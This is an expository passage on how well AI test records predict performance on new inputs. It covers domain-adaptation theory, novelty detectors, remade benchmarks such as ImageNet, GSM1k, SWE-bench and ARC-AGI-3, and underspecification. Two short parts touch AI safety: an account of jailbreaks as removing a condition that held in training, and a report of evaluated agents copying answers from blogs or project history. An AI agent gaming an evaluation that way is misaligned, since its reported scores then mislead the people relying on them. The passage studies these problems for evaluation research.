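Unlike Hoeffding's bound, this result doesn't require i.i.d. inputs. It holds even if the inputs switch from adults to infants halfway through, or if an opponent chooses them. It is one of the few strong guarantees that still hold when the source changes.

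The choice of programming language still affects which programs are short. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore let programs look up anything the predictor already has access to, such as software libraries or the web. A program then counts as short if someone with that access could specify it briefly. They prove that a rival can do substantially better than the average only if its code contains information about the data that the predictor lacked. For example, a rival with next year's results written into its code would do better, but nobody can write that program today.

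The theorem has serious limits:

- No computer can carry out the full calculation, because it would have to determine what every program eventually does.
- The guarantee is comparative. If no accessible program predicts well, the average may not either.
- It covers the total loss, and 10 bits is enough for one disastrous prediction about the first infant.
- It holds for this way of scoring but not for counting mistakes. There are sequences on which the average gets every yes-or-no prediction wrong, while "always yes" or "always no" would be right at least half the time.

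After a long enough run of identical observations, even this ideal predictor gives almost no probability to a change. With unlimited computing power, Russell's chicken would still have expected the farmer to feed it on the day he killed it, unless it also had some information about farmers.

Ebtekar and colleagues apply the problem to AI safety with a word modelled on "grue". They call an answer "saferous" if it is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If that condition holds throughout an AI system's training but not once the system is in use, training on safe answers is equally training on saferous ones. They suggest that most jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get forbidden answers from language models, work by removing such a condition.

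They hope their theory will eventually help with this, but it doesn't yet show which of the two rules a real network learns. They say the evidence that modern networks approximate universal induction is preliminary. "Requires" in their title also seems too strong. A hospital already has some relevant knowledge, so it doesn't need a justification that assumes none. It needs a reason to think that this network's bias suits infants' X-rays, and a universal theorem doesn't provide one.

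### Measuring the distance between two sources

Another approach is to measure how far apart the sources are. Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010) proved the best-known result of this type in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $H$ be the set of rules that a training method could have produced, and let $h$ be the rule it did produce. Leaving aside sampling error,

$$R_{\text{new}}(h)\le R_{\text{old}}(h)+\tfrac12 d+\lambda.$$

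The three terms on the right are:

- $R_{\text{old}}(h)$, the error rate on the old source, which a held-out test estimates.
- $\tfrac12 d$, half the *divergence*. Take any two rules in $H$ and compare how often they disagree on the old source with how often they disagree on the new one. Half the divergence is the largest difference that any pair of rules shows.
- $\lambda$, the smallest total of old and new error that any single rule in $H$ achieves. It is small if one rule works well on both sources.

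The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the rule that achieves $\lambda$.

1. If $h$ is wrong about a new input, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two rules disagree. So $R_{\text{new}}(h)$ is at most $R_{\text{new}}(h^*)$ plus the rate at which they disagree on the new source.
2. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the old source by at most $\tfrac12 d$.
3. On the old source, they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $R_{\text{old}}(h)+R_{\text{old}}(h^*)$.

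Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of $h^*$ sum to $\lambda$. For example, if the old error is 5%, half the divergence is 4 percentage points, and $\lambda$ is 3%, then the new error is at most 12%.

A tester can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs, such as images from the new hospital that no doctor has read yet. She can't estimate $\lambda$ this way, because it includes an error rate on the new source, and counting errors requires the right answers. If she had the right answers for a random sample of new images, she could test the model on them and wouldn't need the bound.

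Suppose a model learnt before 2020 to label certain shadows on the lungs as bacterial pneumonia, and COVID patients then arrive with shadows that look exactly the same. The images are no different from before, so the divergence is zero. But any rule that is right about the earlier patients is wrong about the new ones, so $\lambda$ is large, and the hospital could not detect this from the unlabelled images.

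No method can guarantee an error rate below 50% on the new images if it receives only labelled old images and unlabelled new ones. Two worlds could share all of these data but have opposite right answers for the new images. The method must give the same answers in both worlds, so its two error rates on the new images add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

In *Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Lu and colleagues proved that neither a small divergence nor a small $\lambda$ gives a guarantee if the other may be large. This holds even if the same image always has the same right answer in both sources.

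The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Aaronson and colleagues think its requirement of a small divergence is virtually never met in the cases that matter, and they give an example in which the sources differ by a single pixel.

### One changed pixel

A network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs. By chance, the top-left pixel is red in every training photo. The network then receives a new photo in which that pixel is yellow.

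The standard theorems don't rule out a network that gives wrong answers when a single pixel changes colour, though nobody seriously expects this to matter. Let $x$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let $y$ be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The network may have learnt the rule $x$, or it may have learnt $x\oplus y$, which equals $x$ when the pixel is red and is always wrong when it is yellow. Both rules are perfect on the training photos, where the pixel is always red, and a network can represent them about equally easily.

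In the previous bound, $\lambda$ is zero, because the rule $x$ is right everywhere. But the two rules never disagree on the old source and always disagree on the new one, so half the divergence is 100%. The bound therefore allows any error rate.

Aaronson and colleagues propose to prefer *sparse* rules, which depend on few features of the input. The rule $x$ ignores the corner pixel and $x\oplus y$ doesn't. Suppose the true rule depends on at most $k$ of $n$ features, and the learner considers only rules that do the same. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of training examples they require is

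$$\frac{d+k\log n}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the user will tolerate, and $d$ now measures how flexible the rules are once the $k$ features they use are fixed. This measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the rules can assign yes and no in every possible way. The term $k\log n$ accounts for not knowing which features matter, and it grows slowly with the number of features. With $k=20$, going from one million features to two million raises it from about 276 to about 290.

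With that many examples, every sparse rule that fits them all will very probably have an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on the old source. The same is true on any new source where the features used by the true rule *or* the learned rule occur in the same combinations, with the same probabilities, as before. All other features can change completely.

The step from the old source to the new one doesn't depend on sparsity. Whether the learned rule is right about an input depends only on the features that either rule uses. If those features keep their old distribution, the error rate stays the same. A tester can apply this to a held-out record. In the opening example, if the 2% of untested inputs are new only in respects that neither rule uses, and the features that the rules do use keep their old distribution, the overall limit remains 0.1%.

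A rule that works on one source can fail on another even if each feature is equally common in both. Suppose 10% of the patients at one hospital have a collapsed lung, and exactly those patients have chest drains. A rule that diagnoses a collapsed lung whenever a patient has a drain makes no mistakes there. At a second hospital, 10% have a collapsed lung and 10% have a drain, but they are different patients. The rule is wrong about both groups, or 20% of patients.

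Matching the features that the true rule uses is not enough either. The rule $x\oplus y$ can still fail on all the new photos even if cats and dogs are just as common among them as among the old ones, because it also depends on the pixel. A tester has to know what the learned rule depends on to apply the theorem. She can read this off a linear formula with ten terms, but generally can't do so for an opaque network with billions of adjustable numbers, unless she can find out by inspecting its internals. If the network depends at least slightly on every pixel, the condition requires the whole distribution of images to stay the same, and the theorem adds nothing to an ordinary held-out test.

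Like simplicity, sparsity depends on how one describes the input. "Green" doesn't depend on the date and "grue" does, but the reverse is true in Goodman's other language. Aaronson and colleagues assume that we observe the world through certain distinguished features. They extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of features, which covers some changes of description but not Goodman's.

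If no candidate rule is perfect, the bound on the new error includes $\lambda$ again. Even when the relevant features match exactly, the bound is the lowest achievable training error plus $\lambda$ plus $\varepsilon$. So the theorem removes the need to compare irrelevant features, but we still have to assume that one rule works for both sources.

The team also tried sparsity on US census data. They trained a simple linear model to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000 a year, then applied it to Texans. The data had 711 columns, most of them unrelated to the features that researchers normally use for this task. A penalty on the model's weights controlled how many columns it used. The accuracy figures below average the results for people above and below the income threshold:

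| Columns used | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The models with 102 and 702 columns perform almost equally well in California, but differ by 9.5 percentage points in Texas. Someone with only the Californian results would have had no reason to choose the sparser model. Too much sparsity also hurts, because eight columns leave out useful information.

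The result comes from one pair of states and one type of model, and the team calls it an illustration. They compared the columns one at a time, but the theorem concerns combinations of columns. They also don't know which features the true rule uses. Some columns stood for categories that occur only in California, so they were zero for every Texan. This may explain part of the drop.

### Refusing to answer

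A system can also avoid mistakes on unfamiliar inputs by declining to answer them. If the system in the opening example recognised every input of the untested kind and passed it to a human, it would fail on at most 0.1% of inputs and refuse 2%.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that a version of this is possible even if an opponent chooses the new inputs. Their method needs labelled examples from the old source and a batch of unlabelled new inputs:

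1. Learn a rule $h$ from the labelled examples.
2. Look for another candidate rule that agrees with $h$ on the old examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs.
3. Refuse the new inputs on which the two rules disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rival remains, then answer the remaining inputs with $h$.

The method works because the true rule is one of the candidates and agrees with $h$ on the old examples. If $h$ were wrong about many of the remaining inputs, the true rule would be a rival, and the search would not have stopped.

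With $n$ old examples, $n$ new inputs and candidates of VC dimension $d$, the share of new inputs that the system answers wrongly and the share of ordinary inputs that it refuses are each at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $d=100$ and a million examples, that is about 1%. For inputs from the old source alone, the standard theorems give an error bound of roughly $d/n$, or 0.01%, so protection against arbitrary inputs makes the bound about 100 times larger here.

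There is no useful general limit on refusals among the *new* inputs, and refusals may become more common as the difference between the sources grows. In the opening example, the system might refuse the 2% of untested inputs and a few others. In the cat-and-dog example, if $x\oplus y$ is among the candidates, the method refuses every photo with a yellow corner pixel, because it can't distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one. With a network flexible enough to represent almost any rule, the method could refuse nearly every new input.

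The theorem also assumes that the true rule is among the candidates and that the right answer to a given input never changes, so it wouldn't help with the COVID shadows that look like bacterial pneumonia. And the system has to collect a batch of inputs before answering, but a hospital can't always wait that long. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan study a coarser alternative, a learner that either rejects a whole batch of new inputs or accepts it with a guarantee of low error. The learner must accept if the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones. The three researchers found fast algorithms for some classes of rules that are much simpler than modern networks.

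In practice, developers more often use a novelty detector, which scores how unfamiliar each input is and refuses those above some threshold. One natural design trains a second model to estimate how probable each image is, and refuses improbable ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained such a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photos of house numbers. The model assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers than to new photos of animals and vehicles, so a detector that refused improbable images would have let the house numbers through. On average, the model used about 2.4 bits to encode each colour value in a house number and about 3.5 bits for the kind of photo it was trained on, where fewer bits mean a higher probability.

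A model can assign a very high probability to a plain, smooth image that looks nothing like the images it learnt from. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would suspect that a different coin had been tossed.

Later detectors often use the classifier itself and reject inputs on which it is unsure, or whose internal features lie far from those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these methods measure something other than novelty. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs, and it will be unsure about an ordinary photo of an animal that could be either.

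An imperfect detector can still be useful. If it catches 90% of the untested kind of input in the opening example, the worst-case failure rate falls from 2.1% to about 0.3%. But this requires the detector to catch 90% of that particular kind. Developers measure detectors on strange inputs they already have, such as house numbers or photos of textures, so the detector has a test record of its own. A hospital that relies on it to catch the first patients with a new disease is predicting how it will handle an input that is novel to degree 5 for the detector too.

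## Benchmarks remade with new questions or new conditions

None of these theorems shows how much a system's performance usually changes when its inputs change. Researchers can measure this by building a second version of a test and running the same systems on both. Such comparisons show when old scores have predicted new ones well, but a hospital can't use them to predict how its software will perform on infants.

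### ImageNet, built twice

ImageNet is a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, such as "goldfish" and "throne". During the 2010s, researchers competed to build the model that labelled its test photos most accurately. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made a second test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could:

1. They collected photos from Flickr, the original source, that users had uploaded at around the same time as the old ones.
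2. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 photos and asked them to select the ones that belonged to a given category. The share of workers who select a photo is its selection frequency.
3. For each category, they sampled ten photos so that the selection frequencies matched those of the old test photos. This gave them 10,000 photos.

Every model did worse on the new photos, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in image recognition, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 photos, chance would shift a score by only about one point in either direction.

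An obvious suspect is overfitting, since developers had tuned their models against the same test photos for years. But then the newest models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less than the older ones. In percentages, the new accuracy was roughly

$$\text{new}=1.11\times\text{old}-20.2,$$

so each extra point on the old test came with slightly more than one extra point on the new one. The ranking hardly changed either. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting could still have cost every model about the same amount, which their comparison wouldn't reveal.

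They suspected the choice of photos instead, and built two more test sets from the same pool. When they took the ten photos per category that workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. When they sampled from all photos with a selection frequency of at least 70%, it was 3.2 points lower, compared with 11.8 points lower on the matched set. The team had checked the labels in all three sets. The new photos were supposed to be fresh draws from the tested source (degree 1), but "ImageNet photos" was too imprecise a description for the team to draw from the same source again. The matched set was closer to degree 2, with a higher proportion of difficult photos.

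*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why matching hadn't prevented this. Only about ten workers had judged each photo, so its measured selection frequency depended partly on chance. Suppose nine out of ten workers select a photo. If it comes straight from a Flickr search, where many photos are unclear, it is quite likely to be a mediocre photo that scored high by chance. If it comes from the old test set, it is more likely to be as clear as its score suggests, because ImageNet's makers had already screened it once. New photos can therefore be harder on average than old photos with the same measured frequency.

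When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each photo, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old photos and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 points of the 11.7-point fall in score remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5. By that estimate, most of a well-known failure to generalise came from how the second test was made. A remade test can have its own faults, and a fall in score doesn't show which of the two tests is faulty.

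### Why the ranking survived

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how every score could fall without changing the order. As in the model from psychological testing, success depends on difficulty and ability. A system with skill $s$ labels a photo of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the system's accuracy is

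$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Making the photos harder raises $\mu$, which lowers the number in brackets by the same amount for every system. For example, a drop of 0.4 takes a system from 90% to 81% and a weaker one from 70% to 55%. The better system loses less, and the order stays the same.

The team presents this only as an illustration. It assumes that a photo that is hard for one system is hard for all of them, and the ranking may not hold if that is false. For example, a chest drain makes a collapsed lung easier to detect for a model that relies on drains, but may not help a model that doesn't.

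Rankings can stay the same under much larger changes if developers retrain their models. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) assembled 1,000 categories, different from ImageNet's, from web images that no human had checked. They trained six well-known network designs on these images from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although the best reached only about 50% accuracy, compared with 85% on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that scientists mainly learn rankings from benchmarks, rather than accuracy figures.

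This helps someone who has to choose a network design and will train it on her own data. It is less useful for judging an already trained system, because none of the six networks was tested on ImageNot after training only on ImageNet. Even with a reliable ranking of finished products, a hospital would know which one to prefer but not whether the best is good enough to use.

### A line from old scores to new ones

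Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, examined how widely the relation between old and new scores holds. They trained or collected more than 3,000 models, tested each on data from its training source and from at least one other source, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. With the axes rescaled to stretch differences near 0% and 100%, the points often fell close to a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for. The degrees of novelty in the table are approximate.

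| Old source | New source | Degree of novelty | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | A remake of the same test | 1 to 2 | 0.997 |
| The same | The old test photos with artificial fog | 5 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018 | mixed | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos from some automatic cameras | Photos from cameras elsewhere | mixed | 0.881 |

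The last figure is for models that had first learnt from ImageNet. For models without that preparation, $R^2$ was only 0.536.

A high $R^2$ means that someone who knows the fitted line can work out a model's new score from its old one, but the two scores may still be far apart. To fit the line, a tester needs the results of several other models on new inputs with known right answers, and she could simply run her own model on those inputs.

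*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes a way to estimate accuracy on new data without labels. It builds on an earlier finding about how often two models give the same answer, which anyone can count without knowing the right answer. The rates of agreement on old and new data fall on a line exactly when the accuracies do, and the two lines have the same slope and intercept. A hospital could therefore run several models on unlabelled images, draw the line for agreement, and use it to estimate their accuracy.

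This regularity has been observed, but unlabelled images alone can't guarantee it. If the models all misclassified COVID as bacterial pneumonia, they would agree with one another and all be wrong.

### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues reported exceptions themselves. The clearest was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

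In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues used the same images and found cases in which higher accuracy at the old hospitals went with lower accuracy at the new one. They took ten trained networks, retrained the last layer of each many times, and recorded both accuracies throughout the retraining. For most of the ten networks, the retrained versions eventually gained accuracy at the old hospitals while losing it at the new one. Earlier studies had missed this pattern because they plotted differently trained networks together and included each only at the end of its training. The team also found inverse relations in four of five other datasets, including one in which models sort scientific abstracts by subject and the new abstracts come from a different period.

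Scores on the old and new sources can be inversely related if a feature helps on the old source and misleads on the new one. The more a model relies on that feature, the higher its old score and the lower its new one.

The overall score can also hide such a relation. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four archives of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. Accuracy on the old archives had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on all 71,433 new images. The team then searched for a large subset of the new images on which the relation reversed, and found one of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining.

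It may seem impossible for the relation to reverse on most of the images but not on the whole. Here is an invented example with 100 images:

| | Model A (better old score) | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on 77 images | 60 | 62 |
| Correct on the other 23 | 18 | 10 |
| Correct overall | 78 | 72 |

Model A wins overall because of a large advantage on a minority of images.

Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation with another, to address the objection that anyone who searches for images on which good models fail will find some. Random sets of images showed no reversal, and in PACS, a collection of photos and drawings, they found only a small set of such images. The reversal on X-rays therefore seems to be real, but a hospital couldn't identify those 55,000 images in advance, because finding them took the right answers and hundreds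 of models.

The line may partly reflect how researchers choose their test sets. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most leading test sets of this kind don't change the misleading features in a way that would hurt a model that relies on them. For example, a model that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs can still score well on new patients if drains and collapsed lungs occur together as often as before. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on the original distribution tend to have lower accuracy on the new one.

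Data pooled from several places raise a similar problem, because one place may supply most of the positive cases and a model may learn to recognise the place. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), accuracy on the worst-served group in the old data poorly predicted the same figure in new data. The size of the change in the link between place and label predicted it much better. A developer can vary that link, measure how fast accuracy falls, and use the result to estimate performance under a change of known size.

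Old scores seem to be weak predictors of performance on entirely new categories (degree 5), even under favourable conditions. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) describes networks that scored between 88% and 95% on CIFAR-10. The researchers kept each network fixed and trained a simple classifier on top of it to recognise categories from another dataset. Accuracy and other conventional measures on the old categories only weakly predicted how well the classifier performed.

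### Mathematics problems with the numbers changed

The makers of ImageNet models knew which photos their models had trained on, but language models learn from vast amounts of web text, which may include the test questions. Hardt compares testing these models to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed harder. He suggests training every model on the same practice material before comparing them.

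Another remedy is to write new questions. GSM8K is a popular set of word problems for schoolchildren. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a new set of similar style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word tended to have larger drops. The strongest models of the time lost little or nothing, so their GSM8K scores were a good guide to their performance on problems that were novel to about degree 1. Even the models that seemed to have memorised some answers could solve many of the new problems.

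*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Scores varied from version to version and were usually lower than on the originals. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more, by up to 65%. In a problem about counting the kiwis a boy picked over three days, some models subtracted the five that were described as smaller than average.

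Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) replied in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* that chance alone should make scores vary between versions. A model with a 90% chance of solving each of 100 independent problems will often score between 84% and 96%. Larger numbers can also make a problem harder, so a lower score on a new version needn't mean that the model had memorised the original. Neither point explains the kiwi result, where the irrelevant remark leaves the arithmetic unchanged but creates an unfamiliar combination (degree 3).

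For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) edited 279 difficult competition problems in two ways, once so that the original method still worked and once so that it no longer did. On the second set, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. Some of the errors came from applying the original method anyway. But a problem that needs a different method may simply be harder, for people too. Both models are now old, so the results are better evidence about how to remake a test than about what current models can do.

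### Leaked questions and faulty answer keys

Remaking a test assumes that the old one marked answers correctly. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet images have more than one plausible label, although standard scoring counts only one as correct. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports that several models' predictions matched a corrected set of labels more often than the original labels did. Scores on the original labels closely tracked scores on the corrected ones for the weaker half of the models, but less closely for the best. Among the best models, a higher original score may show only that a model has learnt patterns specific to the original labels.

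SWE-bench Verified had both leaked questions and faulty marking. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The system has to change the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. OpenAI had produced this version in 2024 by having software developers screen out faulty problems. In February 2026, it published an audit and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, describes two findings:

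- Leading models had seen some of the problems during training.
- Of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, and faulty tests are one reason models fail. But it amounts to about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems were faulty.

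A leak can also help a model pass a faulty test. A correct solution may fail such a test because the test requires a detail that the problem never mentions. A model trained on the official solution may reproduce that detail and pass. On such problems, a pass is better evidence of memorization than of skill, and the highest scores may be the least trustworthy. Scores on the sound, unleaked problems would still be informative if we could identify those problems.

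AI agents can look for answers during a test, so removing the questions from their training data isn't enough. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, describe agents that found solutions to security puzzles on blogs, or found a later version of the code in a project's history. They also report errors that lowered scores, including a scoring bug that reduced one model's measured performance by 16%. They recommend reading agents' logs, since a pass-or-fail result doesn't show whether an agent fixed a bug or copied the fix.

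### A test built for novelty

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The player has to work out by trial and error what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions this takes compared with human players. The foundation keeps some of the games hidden from the public to limit leaks.

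The games were novel to degree 5 for a model that had never encountered games of this kind, and its record on other tests was a poor guide to how it would do on them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best score among leading models at release was 0.50%, although these models did very well on many older benchmarks.

Later scores were much higher. The foundation reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Anyone who concluded from the 0.50% that language models couldn't learn unfamiliar games would have been wrong within months. But the games may have been less novel to the later models. Once developers know the format and can practise on public games, a hidden game is a new example of a known kind of task. The results don't show how much of the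 improvement came from such practice, or how much would carry over to another unfamiliar kind of task.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes observations to the model, manages what the model keeps from earlier steps, and carries out its actions. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which doesn't favour any provider, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working record of the game. Both scores date from the same day, so the difference doesn't reflect progress between tests.

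The 37-point gap shows that each score measures GPT-6 Astra together with a harness, so the system S in the inference from a test record to a new input is that combination. The lower score is no more the model's true ability than the higher one, because the standard harness is also software that may suit some models better than others. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, while the other score is more relevant to someone who will use the model with OpenAI's features. If a company builds its own harness, neither score is a test record for the system it will use.

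A score is hard to interpret unless we know what budget and tools the agent had. Kirgis and colleagues add the budget to the description of the system, because an agent may fail only for lack of time or computing power. They also report that supplying missing tools frequently improves performance by more than 10%.

Even a chatbot that answers single questions can behave differently under new conditions. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 questions about social bias and safety, drawn from two benchmarks, to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant. They used both the ChatGPT website and the programming interface through which developers usually run benchmarks, and asked each question three times with web search on and three times with it off. With search off, answers from the website were slightly less accurate than those from the programming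 interface. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 points and, on one benchmark, reversed which of the two was more accurate. In some conditions, the model answered as many as 21% of the questions inconsistently when asked them again.

The questions were identical throughout, so comparing the inputs would have found nothing new. Hidden instructions, filters and search results changed the system. Most people use the model through the website, so a benchmark that developers ran through the programming interface tested a slightly different system.

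### Predicting success on a single new question

The studies so far compare average scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to predict whether a model will answer one particular question correctly. Their method rates what each question demands, in roughly these steps:

1. Define 18 scales, such as attention, logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and how unusual the question is. Written descriptions explain what each level means, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more.
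2. Have a language model rate every test question on every scale.
3. Record which questions the system under test answers correctly.
4. Train a small statistical model to predict success from the 18 ratings.
5. Rate a new question and read off the predicted chance of success.

The test record also gives a profile of the system, made up of its ability on each scale. Ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which the system succeeds half the time. Two systems with the same average score can have very different profiles, for instance if one is stronger in knowledge and the other in reasoning.

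The method is promising because it describes a question's novelty by the demands the question makes, not only by its subject. A question about a subject that no test covered is novel to degree 5 by subject. But if it requires level 3 reasoning and level 2 knowledge, and the record contains many questions with those demands, its novelty is close to degree 1 on the scales. Deciding whether to predict from the second description is Goodman's problem again. Zhou and colleagues test that description by leaving whole tasks and whole benchmarks out of the training data and predicting the results on them.

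The study tested this on 15 language models and 63 tasks. Predictions from the ratings were better than those from methods that used the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting the performance of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That accuracy is less impressive if the model usually succeeds, because always predicting success for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly is right 80% of the time without any ratings.

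The method also has limits for very unfamiliar inputs. The "unfamiliar" benchmarks were still sets of questions with known answers, much like the training data. If a question demands more than any tested question did, the prediction is an extrapolation (degree 4). The ratings come from a language model, which may misjudge a question that is too hard for it. Developers have to collect a new record whenever they change the system, and the GPT-6 Astra results suggest that they should also do so when they change the harness.

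The scales were also written to describe what makes questions hard in general, but a system may fail for unrelated reasons. Two X-rays of collapsed lungs, one with a chest drain and one without, might demand the same attention, knowledge and reasoning from a radiologist. Predictions based on those demands would then give both the same chance of success, even for a model that relies on the drain to detect a collapsed lung.

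## Experiments in which equal test scores hide different rules

A model that relies on chest drains to find collapsed lungs has learnt a shortcut. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and the usual test but fails on other inputs where the intended rule would work. Researchers study shortcuts by training a model on data that several rules fit, then giving it inputs for which those rules give different answers.

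### A hundred copies of one language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Here the task was to decide whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither. All copies were trained on the same examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting values of a final layer that produced the answer.

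Every copy correctly answered between 83.6% and 84.8% of held-out examples from the same source. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93% of the examples.

The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of questions written to expose shortcuts. One such shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This gives the right answer for "Finally she turned back to him" and "She turned to him", but the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On questions like the second example, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would get 50%. Some copies had apparently learnt the shortcut almost perfectly, and even the best was unreliable.

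*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the copies that used sentence structure and the copies that relied on shared words had ended up in separate valleys of a landscape where height stands for error. Training moves a model roughly downhill in this landscape, so more training on the same data would probably not have turned one kind of copy into the other.

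### Underspecification in ordinary systems

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. This becomes a problem when those models disagree on other inputs.

Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. Let $\beta$ be the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and $D$ the average number of days they remain infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate

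$$\beta-\frac{1}{D}.$$

Early case counts determine the difference $\beta - 1/D$ but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=1.2$ with $D=1$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. But in the standard model of an epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. A forecaster could tell the two cases apart by finding out how long patients stay infectious, the kind of local fact that Norton says justifies a prediction.

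D'Amour and colleagues found similar ambiguity in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary test photos, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photos, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies' ordinary scores didn't reliably predict which would do better on the pixelated photos. The linear relation between old and new accuracy helps little here because the old scores are almost identical.

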